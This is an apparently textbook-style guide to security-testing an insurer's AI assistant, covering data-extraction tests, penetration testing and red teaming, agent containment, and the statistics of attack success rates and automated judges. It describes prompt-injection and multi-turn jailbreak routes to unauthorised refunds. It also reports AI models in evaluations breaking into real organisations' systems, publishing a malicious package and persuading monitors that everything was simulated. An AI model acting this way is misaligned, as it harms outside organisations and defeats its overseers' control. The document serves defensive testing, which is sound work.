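For the extraction test, the tester uses the chat window as a customer would. They might give the opening lines of a planted transcript and ask for the rest, or ask about the invented customer by name. The tester makes 200 attempts for each planted transcript, and the test fails if any claim number appears in a response. The detection program should also recognise numbers written as words or with spaces between the digits, to avoid the blind spot in the output filter study.

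Longer numbers are harder to guess by luck. With eight digits, 200 random guesses have a 1 in 500,000 chance of hitting a particular number and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting any of the 50, so if a number comes out, the model has almost certainly memorised it. With four digits, each number would have a 2% chance of turning up by luck, and the tester should expect about one false success among the 50.

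For the membership test, the tester uses the weights to calculate the probability the model assigns to each transcript, word by word. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The tester sets a threshold that only one of the 50 transcripts kept out of training exceeds. If the model has memorised nothing, about one of the 50 planted transcripts should exceed it too. If 20 do, the model's probabilities reveal which texts it trained on. Without the draw by lot, a tester who compared June's real transcripts with July's might get higher probabilities for June's simply because they mentioned the same hailstorm as the training data.

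Customers can't see these probabilities in the chat window, so the membership test assumes a stronger attacker than the extraction test, which makes it useful as a warning. The tester can get a similar warning about a single claim number by comparing its probability with those of 999 random alternatives in the same sentence. Without memorisation, the true number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the most probable. If the true number ranks first in several transcripts, the model has stored the numbers, even if 200 tries in the chat failed to extract any of them.

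Tools differ in which of these tests they cover. According to the Exchange's review, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox covers membership inference but not disclosure of data in a model's answers, so the insurer may have to write its own extraction test.

The number of copies also affects the result, since models memorise repeated text more easily. Real transcripts contain repetition, such as when a customer pastes the same complaint into five conversations. The insurer can imitate this by planting 40 of the transcripts once and the other ten five times each. If the model reproduces only the repeated ones, the insurer can remove duplicates before the next fine-tuning and still train on the rest.

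## Penetration testing and red teaming

The insurer's adversarial tests cover attacks somebody has already thought of. To find others, the insurer uses penetration testers and a red team, who choose their own methods.

### How the two differ

*NIST 800-53 CA-8*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, contains the penetration testing entry from NIST's general catalogue of security controls. In the standard method it describes, testers first study the system with full knowledge of it, then identify possible vulnerabilities, and finally check whether an attacker could exploit them. A red team starts from the harm it wants to cause, and its methods may include tricking an employee.

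| | Penetration test | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Listed machines, accounts and services | Any route to the chosen harm that the rules don't forbid |
| Starting knowledge | The system's design, plus an ordinary customer's access | What a real attacker could find out |
| End point | The testers have covered every part, or time runs out | The team has caused the harm, or time runs out |
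| Product | A list of weaknesses, each with a severity and a suggested fix | An account of every route tried, and of who or what noticed |

Suppose the insurer's web server runs an outdated library that lets an outsider crash it. Penetration testers would report this, but a red team trying to steal refunds might not mention it, because crashing the server wouldn't help them. The red team might instead discover that employees approve almost any refund late on a Friday, which penetration testers would miss if they only checked a list of machines.

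Before it signs a contract, the insurer should ask which column of the table describes the service it is buying, because suppliers also use the terms loosely. *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), a guide from the testing firm Schellman, treats "AI Red Teaming" as another name for a penetration test that includes AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed research and industry practice and argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

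### Scope and rules of engagement

Testers and the system's owner agree on written rules of engagement before the work starts, because a test can do damage. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples: a large network scan can overload a service, an attack on a database can change or delete records, and a working exploit can expose private data. According to NIST's entry, the rules should also reflect the techniques the owner expects real attackers to use.

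The insurer's rules might read:

- The testers attack refunds and claims only in the staging copy. On the live servers, they may look for weaknesses but not exploit them.
- They get the design documents, one customer account and two weeks.
- They may read at most five records to prove that they could read more.
- They scan the live network only at night, and they never delete data.
- They log everything they do and hand over the whole log.
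- They phone a named employee at once if they reach real customer data or a supplier's system.

The live servers are on the list because some mistakes, such as a port that someone forgot to close, may exist only there.

A dispute in October was about rules of this kind. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, ran AI agents against Anthropic under a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The Washington Post obtained a draft of Cathedral's report. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral wrote that its agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages in less than 12 hours by exploiting third-party business software. Cathedral also says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

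Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but no customer conversations, source code or model weights. It said they had first tried for several days to break into its own software but failed. Its monitoring flagged some of their activity before they reported it, and it cut off their access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

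Each company has an interest in its own version of events, and Chowdhary notes that nobody has independently settled the matter. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's request. According to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

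The case also shows that setting the scope is difficult, because the rules can exclude a route that a criminal would take. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that a third party owns or runs, so a tester who followed it strictly would have stopped at the third-party software. The reward programme may have had different terms in October, however, and press reports say Anthropic complained about incomplete disclosure, not the choice of target.

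The insurer has no right to authorise an attack on the company that hosts its email, so it needs that supplier's written permission before testing the supplier's systems. If the supplier refuses, the testers can still check the parts that the insurer controls, such as which employees' accounts the email service accepts and what each account can read. The insurer records the rest as untested.

Outside researchers also want to know that a company won't sue them. HackerOne, which runs programmes of this kind for many companies, uses the term "safe harbor" for a company's statement that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. The US Department of Justice stopped seeking criminal charges for such research four years ago, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne is now trying to get companies to offer similar protection to people who study flaws in AI systems. A safe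 harbour does not widen the scope, so it would not protect a tester who accidentally accessed the email host's servers.

The rules should also settle who may publish the results, and when. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers in its reward programme to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else about a vulnerability.

### A penetration test, layer by layer

The OWASP AI Exchange divides a penetration test of an AI agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure and the messages between agents. It has a separate list for retrieval systems, which starts with the software that takes in and indexes documents. Combined for the insurer's assistant, the two lists give a plan like this:

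| Layer | What the testers try |
|---|---|
| Model | Send an email that makes the assistant describe a £40 refund as an address check, so that the customer presses the confirmation button |
| Tools | Intercept the request that the browser sends when a customer confirms a refund, and change the claim number |
| Infrastructure | Look for passwords and keys in the web page's code; try to make the assistant delete entries from the log of its own actions |
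| Ingestion and index | Upload a malformed PDF to crash or take over the parser; try to write to the index without going through the parser |
| Messages between agents | Forge a message from the email agent to the refund agent, if the insurer has split the assistant in two |

The log deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests, because the insurer judges most of its other tests by the logs of the refund service and the mail server. If an attacker can make the assistant alter those logs, a clean result in any of these tests is much weaker evidence that the assistant is secure.

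Testers learn most by combining weaknesses from different layers. Suppose the parser fetches any picture that an email links to. The testers send an email whose picture link points to a settings page inside the insurer's network, which the parser can open but they can't (an attack called server-side request forgery). The parser stores the page's text as part of the email, filed under the testers' own claim. The testers log in as an ordinary customer, read the email and find the password for the search index. Somebody has left the index open to the internet, so they can use the password to read every customer's claims.

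The testers have broken R1 without attacking the model, much as Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's data through ordinary business software. Each weakness might have looked minor if reported separately. Schellman therefore advises owners to let testers demonstrate the full impact of a weakness, within the agreed scope, instead of stopping once they find it.

The answers to Schellman's other questions help testers decide where to spend the two weeks. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface can leave much of the model's hosting to the provider and should concentrate on its keys, its logs and the way it displays answers. The insurer hosts and fine-tunes its own model, so its testers must also examine access to the model's files, the training data and whether that data could leak.

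### Planning a red-team exercise

The insurer gives its red team one goal, to obtain £1,000 in refunds that nobody is owed. A single £40 refund might be luck, but to reach £1,000 the team needs a method that works repeatedly. The insurer also finds out whether anyone notices. The exercise runs in the staging copy, where the employees who normally review suspicious payments do the same job.

The Exchange recommends a team with expertise in both machine learning and attacking computer systems. For retrieval, it adds search engineering, because many failures there come from the configuration rather than the model. The insurer also includes a fraud investigator. The team starts with a customer account, a repair garage's login and an outside email address.

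The insurer gives the team six weeks, starting ten days before it collects the month's support transcripts. Two weeks would be too short, because the insurer fine-tunes the model on these transcripts only once a month. If the team plants odd conversations in them, it must wait for the next model to see whether they had any effect.

**Long conversations.** The team also reframes requests a little at a time because, according to the Exchange, a limit may fail only at the tenth turn or later. A team member might begin by asking how refunds work and, a few turns later, ask what a customer with a scratched door would receive. They then ask the assistant to fill in the form as an illustration, and finally to submit the form "we agreed on". The team records the turn at which the limit failed, then repeats the conversation from the start to see whether it fails again. None of the insurer's five requirements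 covers this route, but the red team can still find it because its goal concerns money, not where the instruction comes from.

The Exchange treats human oversight as another target, open to attack through urgency, confusion or fatigue. The team could test this by sending 60 harmless refund requests that all need an employee's approval and adding a false one near the end. If the employee approves it, the insurer should change the procedure, perhaps by sending fewer requests for approval, rather than blame the employee.

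A manager outside the team can halt the exercise at any moment, and must do so if the team reaches real customer data. If the team reaches £1,000, it reports the route at once and spends the remaining time looking for a different one, because an insurer that blocks only the first route may still be easy to steal from. After the exercise, the assistant team adds every attack that worked to its fixed test set, so that these attacks run again after each change.

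### What a usable finding contains

Suppose the red team writes a note into a claim record through the garage's login, and the assistant sometimes pays a refund when it reads the note. Reporting only that "garage notes can trigger refunds" would not help the developers much, because they might try it once, see nothing happen and close the ticket.

The Exchange wants each finding to include the steps to reproduce it and the rate at which it reproduces. The insurer's report would therefore give:

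- the exact text of the note, the login used and the customer's question that led the assistant to read it;
- the version of the model, the system prompt and the filter settings;
- the result of 20 runs, in which the assistant attempted a refund 8 times and the refund service paid twice;
- the ledger entries for the two payments;
- the requirement that it breaks, which is R2, and the person who has to fix it.

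The assistant followed the note in 40% of runs, and the confirmation step stopped six of the eight attempts. These two rates call for different fixes. The developers need to know why the confirmation step let the other two attempts through.

The rate also determines how many runs are needed to check a fix. If the service pays in 10% of runs, five clean runs after a fix are weak evidence that it worked, because there is a 59% chance of seeing no payment even if nothing has changed. With 30 clean runs, that chance falls to about 4%.

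To decide which findings about agents to fix first, the Exchange considers how much the agent can do without a person, whether the effect persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. For retrieval, another factor is whether a weakness affects one document or a shared source. Several of these factors make the garage note a higher priority. It stays in the record, so every customer who asks about that claim triggers it again, and a garage can write the same note into 200 claims. If each customer asks once and the service pays £40 one time in ten, the notes cost the insurer about £800.

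### People and automated attackers

Large exercises have mostly involved people so far. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025) describes Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products. The company's red teams imitate real attacks on complete systems to go beyond benchmarks that test only the model. The paper acknowledges healthy scepticism about how well current red teaming works.

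People were better than the automated search at manipulating models in the 2025 study of 12 defences, but they later lost to OpenAI's GPT-Red. Lin and colleagues compared people and AI agents at penetration testing on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each for at least ten hours' work. The people and agents used the same kind of machine and started with a student's permissions. The researchers also tested ARTEMIS, agent software they built in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models and a separate component checks findings before submission. They counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work.

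The score rewards both severity and technical difficulty. These are some of the results:

| Tester | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

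The better version of ARTEMIS came second, beating nine of the ten professionals. It also came second on severity alone, behind a different professional, so its rank does not depend on the unusual decision to reward difficulty.

GPT-5 appears three times in the table with very different scores, so the software around a model matters a great deal. The difference barely shows on Cybench, a standard benchmark of hacking puzzles, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. If a supplier offers the insurer an automated penetration test and quotes its score on puzzles like these, the insurer learns little about how the tool would do on a real network.

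Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the actual saving is probably smaller. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while a member of the IT department monitored the network. Somebody also had to remove the false findings, which made up nearly half of what ARTEMIS submitted with GPT-5.

The professionals differed from one another almost as much as from the machines. Together they found 49 vulnerabilities, but nobody found more than 13. Most of them found the same two, but most of the rest were each found by only one or two people. A company that hires a single tester for ten hours should therefore expect to miss many vulnerabilities, even if the tester is very good.

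The agents' results are out of date because the study used models from 2025. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, whereas models in the Anthropic tests that went wrong in 2026 kept up an attack for 10 to 34 hours. The weaknesses that Lin and colleagues noted, such as trouble with graphical interfaces, may also have shrunk. The insurer should now use agents for broad searches of the network, but it still needs people to decide which findings matter and to run the parts of the exercise that involve deceiving employees.

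### Keeping automated attackers contained

An agent that will try anything to reach its target may attack something that isn't part of the test. Anthropic tests its models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden text. In July it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises. Neither company noticed. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January.

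- Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four separate runs, it attacked the real company instead, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used a password stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.
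- An internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI announced that several of its models had reached Hugging Face's systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. In October, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions (Southern, *Anthropic Says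 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had treated real systems as simulated because their prompt described a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Under either explanation, Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline.

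The insurer plans to use an AI agent as one of its attackers, so the agent needs its own checks before each run. Most of these checks follow the advice in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

1. **Block outbound traffic, then test the block.** A technician logs in to the agent's machine and tries to open an outside website, look up an outside address and send an email to a private account. All three attempts must fail. The technician repeats this before every run, because a setting that was right last month may have changed. The agent can still reach the staging copy and the interface of the model that drives it.
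2. **Use dummy credentials.** The staging copy contains invented customers and passwords that work nowhere else. The key to the model's interface stays outside the agent's machine, so the agent can't take it or use it for anything else.
3. **Make sure the target exists.** In at least two of Anthropic's cases, the model went looking elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. The technician checks that the refund service is running and that the task has a solution. Every invented company gets a web address ending in ".test", which can't belong to a real one.
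4. **Write the scope as instructions.** Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access", since the second may be false. The prompt lists the permitted machines and actions. The insurer also gives the agent a command that ends the run, in view of what Opus 4.6 did when it couldn't stop.
5. **Monitor the run live, with a way to stop it.** A program cuts the connection and alerts an employee as soon as the agent tries to contact a machine that isn't on the list. The program should look at network traffic and not only at the agent's written reasoning. When Anthropic tried monitors that read the reasoning afterwards, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that everything was simulated persuaded them too.
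6. **Know whom to call.** Anthropic identified its first three cases on a Friday and notified the organisations on the following Monday, but by Thursday it had still not managed to reach one of them. The insurer keeps a list of contacts at its suppliers and hosting companies, and enough records to tell them which machine the agent touched and when.

No single check is enough. OpenAI's models got out of a properly sealed environment, so Anthropic also recommends asking the model to try to escape beforehand, without internet access and under close supervision. Blocking all traffic isn't always possible, for example if the insurer wants an agent to examine its live website. In a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The insurer should therefore allow traffic only to the website's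 address and have someone watch throughout.

The choice of model also affects the risk. Anthropic's test models ran without the filters that normally block hacking. The company found that the filters on its released model, Claude Fable 5, would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But safeguards can also block legitimate tests. In the university study, Claude Code refused the task and found nothing. An insurer that obtains a less restricted model to avoid such refusals gives up one layer of protection and must rely more on the others.

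### Independent testers and insiders

NIST's entry on penetration testing allows either insiders or outsiders to do the testing and leaves the degree of independence to a risk assessment. Insiders know the system and can test it every week, but they also have deadlines and may too easily explain a warning away. Anthropic reports that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use too long.

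Outside testers have weaknesses too. A firm that sells security products gains from a dramatic finding, as Cathedral might. Handing work to another company can also cause misunderstandings, and one of these left Anthropic's test machines online.

Even so, the fourth Anthropic case is a good argument for outside review. Anthropic had already searched its records and reported three cases, but that search had missed some transcripts. It found the fourth case while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, before METR had begun its investigation.

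An outside tester's independence is of little use without access to internal information. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. An outside firm that has two weeks and a customer account, but no logs or design documents, may learn very little even if it is entirely independent.

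The insurer's own staff run the routine tests, and it hires outsiders for the penetration test and most of the red teaming. The head of security chooses the firm and receives its report directly, so the assistant team can't soften the findings first. The insurer also changes firms every two years, because the ten professionals who tested the university network found such different problems.

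## Reading the results: what a success rate shows and what it does not

Suppose the system made no unrequested payments in the tests for R2, either in 3,000 runs of the 300 malicious emails or in the 20 adaptive attacks. The model attempted 24 such payments, but another control blocked them. The insurer's managers want to know how often an attack will succeed after launch, and they can't assume the rate will be zero just because the testers saw no successes.

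### What a run of failures can show

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. To find the highest rate that n clean tries leave plausible, set the chance of seeing them to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

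For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 clean tries, the insurer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided n is above 30.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a tester would see 300 clean tries at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the insurer had reason to believe before the test.

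### Success within k attempts

A rate below 1% may sound safe, but attackers can try again. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. A tester should therefore report success within k attempts, the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves at least once in k tries, and choose k to suit the attacker:

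| Attacker | Suitable k |
|---|---|
| A fraudster who uploads edited versions of one photograph | 100, as in the plan for R5, or 3 if the upload page locks the claim after three rejections |
| An outsider who sends emails until somebody notices | The number of emails that would probably get through first, perhaps 100 |
| A garage that writes the same note into 200 claims | The number of times customers will ask about those claims |
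| Someone who rehearses on a downloaded copy of the model | No fixed number; the insurer needs an adaptive test with a stated budget |

The insurer can't always calculate an attacker's chance of succeeding within k attempts from the average success rate. Suppose that 1% of runs succeed on average. Each of the 300 emails might work 1% of the time, or three emails might always work and the rest never. An attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of success in the first case but only 1% in the second. If the attacker sends 100 different emails instead, the chance is still 63% in the first case but about 70% in the second.

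Real results also show such differences. VentureBeat reported attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If every attempt had carried the same 17.8% chance, the attacker would have succeeded in 99% of cases by the 24th attempt, so some cases must have been much harder than others.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of tries increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters in a harmful request worked less often on the first try than adding text written by a specially trained model, but it had the higher success rate by the 15th try.

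Feng and colleagues also offer a way to forecast success over many tries from a smaller test. They estimate how widely the success rate varies between requests and summarise that variation in a number, α. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n tries, then for a larger number N:

S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 70% should succeed within 1,000. In their experiments, forecasts from 100 tries to 1,000 were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's observed rate is its true rate, was wrong by 12.0 points. It assumes that a request that failed 100 times can never succeed, although by the 3/n rule its true rate could be almost 3%. The insurer has no payments to fit α to, but it could use the model's 24 blocked attempts.

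### What counts as one try

The 3/n rule has conditions. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, requires independent events with a constant probability. The insurer's 3,000 runs don't meet this requirement, because ten runs of one email are ten samples of the model's response to that email, not ten samples of what attackers might send. Emails that use the same technique may also succeed or fail together. The upper limit depends heavily on what the insurer counts as a separate try:

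| Unit | Clean tries | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Email | 300 | 1.0% |
| Technique | 25 | 11% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, suggests a standard correction from survey statistics. If there are m runs per email, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then:

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

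The insurer can estimate ρ from the model's blocked attempts. If two emails triggered an attempt in all ten of their runs and four others in one run each, ρ is about 0.83, so the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 350 independent runs. Kaur treats this number as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the dependence between runs for a proper confidence interval.

Reports often leave out the information needed for such a correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. The card reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five answers per prompt, and for one of the four prompts about half the answers were bad. A reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts lead to harmful responses, but can't estimate the share of answers that are harmful, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

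Adaptive attacks depart even further from these conditions, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones and the chance of success can rise as the attack goes on. Deep and colleagues saw no leak through their output filter in 15,000 attempts, but those attempts came from six runs in which each round built on the last. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one try, however many prompts it contains. By that count, Deep and colleagues made six tries, and six tries without a leak are compatible with a 39% chance that the next one finds a leak. Applying 3/n to the 15,000 attempts would instead put the leak rate below 0.02%. The reason to trust the filter is therefore how its code works rather than the 15,000 attempts.

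Another defence in the same study shows how misleading the 3/n rule can be. It held for 276 rounds of ten attempts, at which point the rule would have put the rate of critical leaks at about 0.1% or less, but it broke in the next round.

The insurer's 20 adaptive attacks, each with up to 100 revisions, therefore count as 20 tries, not 2,000. With no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is 14%. That limit assumes each attack started afresh. If one tester used lessons from the first attack in the other 19, the insurer has fewer than 20 independent tries.

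### When the judge makes mistakes

The insurer can count unrequested refunds from the payment log. It may need a language model to judge whether each attempt produced misleading advice or revealed personal data in reworded form, and that model will make mistakes.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 attempts really succeed. The judge detects 90% of the successes and wrongly reports 2% of the failures as successes:

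| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real successes | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 real failures | 198 | 9,702 |

The judge counts 288 successes, a rate of about 2.9%, but more than two-thirds of them are false. With this judge, even a perfectly secure system would have a measured success rate of 2% and fail a 1% threshold.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the attacker gets 100 tries at each goal, the judge will report at least one success for 87% of goals even if the system never fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem with real attacks and 6,642 human labels. It covers only answers that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and people agreed with that judge on just 1,437 of them. Four other judges did little better than chance on average when tested on a balanced selection of these answers. The selection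 made the task unusually hard, since it left out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But the hard cases determine a reported success rate, and an attack that generates thousands of answers will produce many of them.

If the insurer knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

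true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the correct 1%. To find the error rates, the insurer compares the judge with people:

1. **Use answers from the same test.** The insurer takes them from the system and attacks it is measuring, because a judge that works well on one model's answers may do badly on another's.
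2. **Hide the judge's verdict.** Two people label each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the verdict, which the paper acknowledges would have pulled the labels towards it.
3. **Calculate both error rates.** As with the insurer's filter, overall accuracy says little when attacks rarely succeed.
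4. **Label enough failures.** When successes are rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. By the formula that Lee and colleagues give, 200 labelled failures leave a margin of about 2.2 percentage points either side of the corrected 1%, from this source alone. With 2,000, the margin is about 0.7 points.

The correction can fail when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used it to estimate how often recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one set of films, the false-alarm rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula's denominator is then close to zero.

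When the rate is low, a simpler option is for an employee of the insurer to read every run the judge reports as a success and discard the false alarms. In the example, that would be about 86 of 3,000 runs, which takes an afternoon. A random sample of the remaining 2,914 runs would probably contain no successes, so to see how many the judge misses, the tester can give it examples of known successes.

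A published accuracy figure can't replace this check. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers, 270 of them harmful. Precision is the share of the judge's reported successes that are real:

| Judge | Precision | Harmful answers detected |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
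| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The last three are small general models with an untuned prompt, so larger models may do much better. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. At that rate, its precision would fall to about 6% if only 1% of the answers were harmful instead of almost half. Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, but this works only if the tester measures precision on the same data, and it doesn't correct for successes the judge missed.

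### When two success rates can be compared

Developers and buyers often compare attack success rates to decide which model is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound. They treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attacker with certain resources achieves a certain kind of goal. Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (conceptual coherence) and the tests measure those probabilities accurately (measurement validity).

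Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on the model Llama 2, one with a success rate of 89% and the other with 31%. The first attack sampled 392 answers to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and counted a success if the most promising answer was harmful. The second attack got one answer per request. If each answer had just a 1% chance of being harmful, the probability of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 tries would be 98%. The two rates are therefore not comparable, because one measures success within 392 attempts and the other measures success on the first.

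To test repetition without any clever attack, Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with its answers set to vary widely. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 sophisticated attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims that an attack is clever should first show that it beats simple repetition.

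A comparison can also be invalid because the judge makes different errors on each system, even if its overall accuracy is the same. For example, two systems might each give in to half of all attacks, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on one system, but detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the other, the measured success rates would be 60% and 46%. The test questions can be invalid too. One set of "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable rule.

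The insurer can't conclude that Claude Fable 5 is safer than GPT-6 Sol from their reported indirect injection rates of 0.41% and 2.87%, because the developers used different attacks and settings. The insurer's own results for May and June are easier to compare if it keeps the emails, the number of tries and the scoring rule the same, though it still needs a statistical test to check whether chance could explain any difference. It should also recheck any model it uses as a judge, because June's assistant might write in a style that the judge misreads.

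Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply their argument to red teaming that only looks for examples. The red team's discovery that a garage note can trigger a refund is useful even without a success rate that can be compared with others.

### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur asks a related question about a single system, which is how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. The answer depends on three conditions:

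- **Statistical sufficiency:** the test has enough independent tries to separate an acceptable success rate from an unacceptable one.
- **Distributional validity:** the test inputs resemble what the system will meet in use.
- **Structural generalisation:** the system resists the underlying attack and not just the wording in the test.

More data helps only with the first condition. If the insurer ran its 300 emails another 100 times each, it would learn nothing about a technique that none of the emails uses. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user messages and found that the prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the messages. But the messages came from ordinary users, so the prompts might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

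For the first condition, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the success rate is an unacceptable p, or it is an acceptable fraction r of that. Each clean try makes the unacceptable rate a little less plausible. After n clean tries, the odds in its favour have changed by the factor:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the tester needs about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) clean tries. Kaur's figures for r = 0.5, where the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, are:

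| Effect on the odds | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur sets τ at 1 / (L × O), where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one, and O is the odds before the test that the system is unsafe. If the insurer judges L to be 100 and starts from even odds, it needs the bottom row. The numbers in the table also depend on r. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unacceptable one, 255 clean tries would be enough instead of 458.

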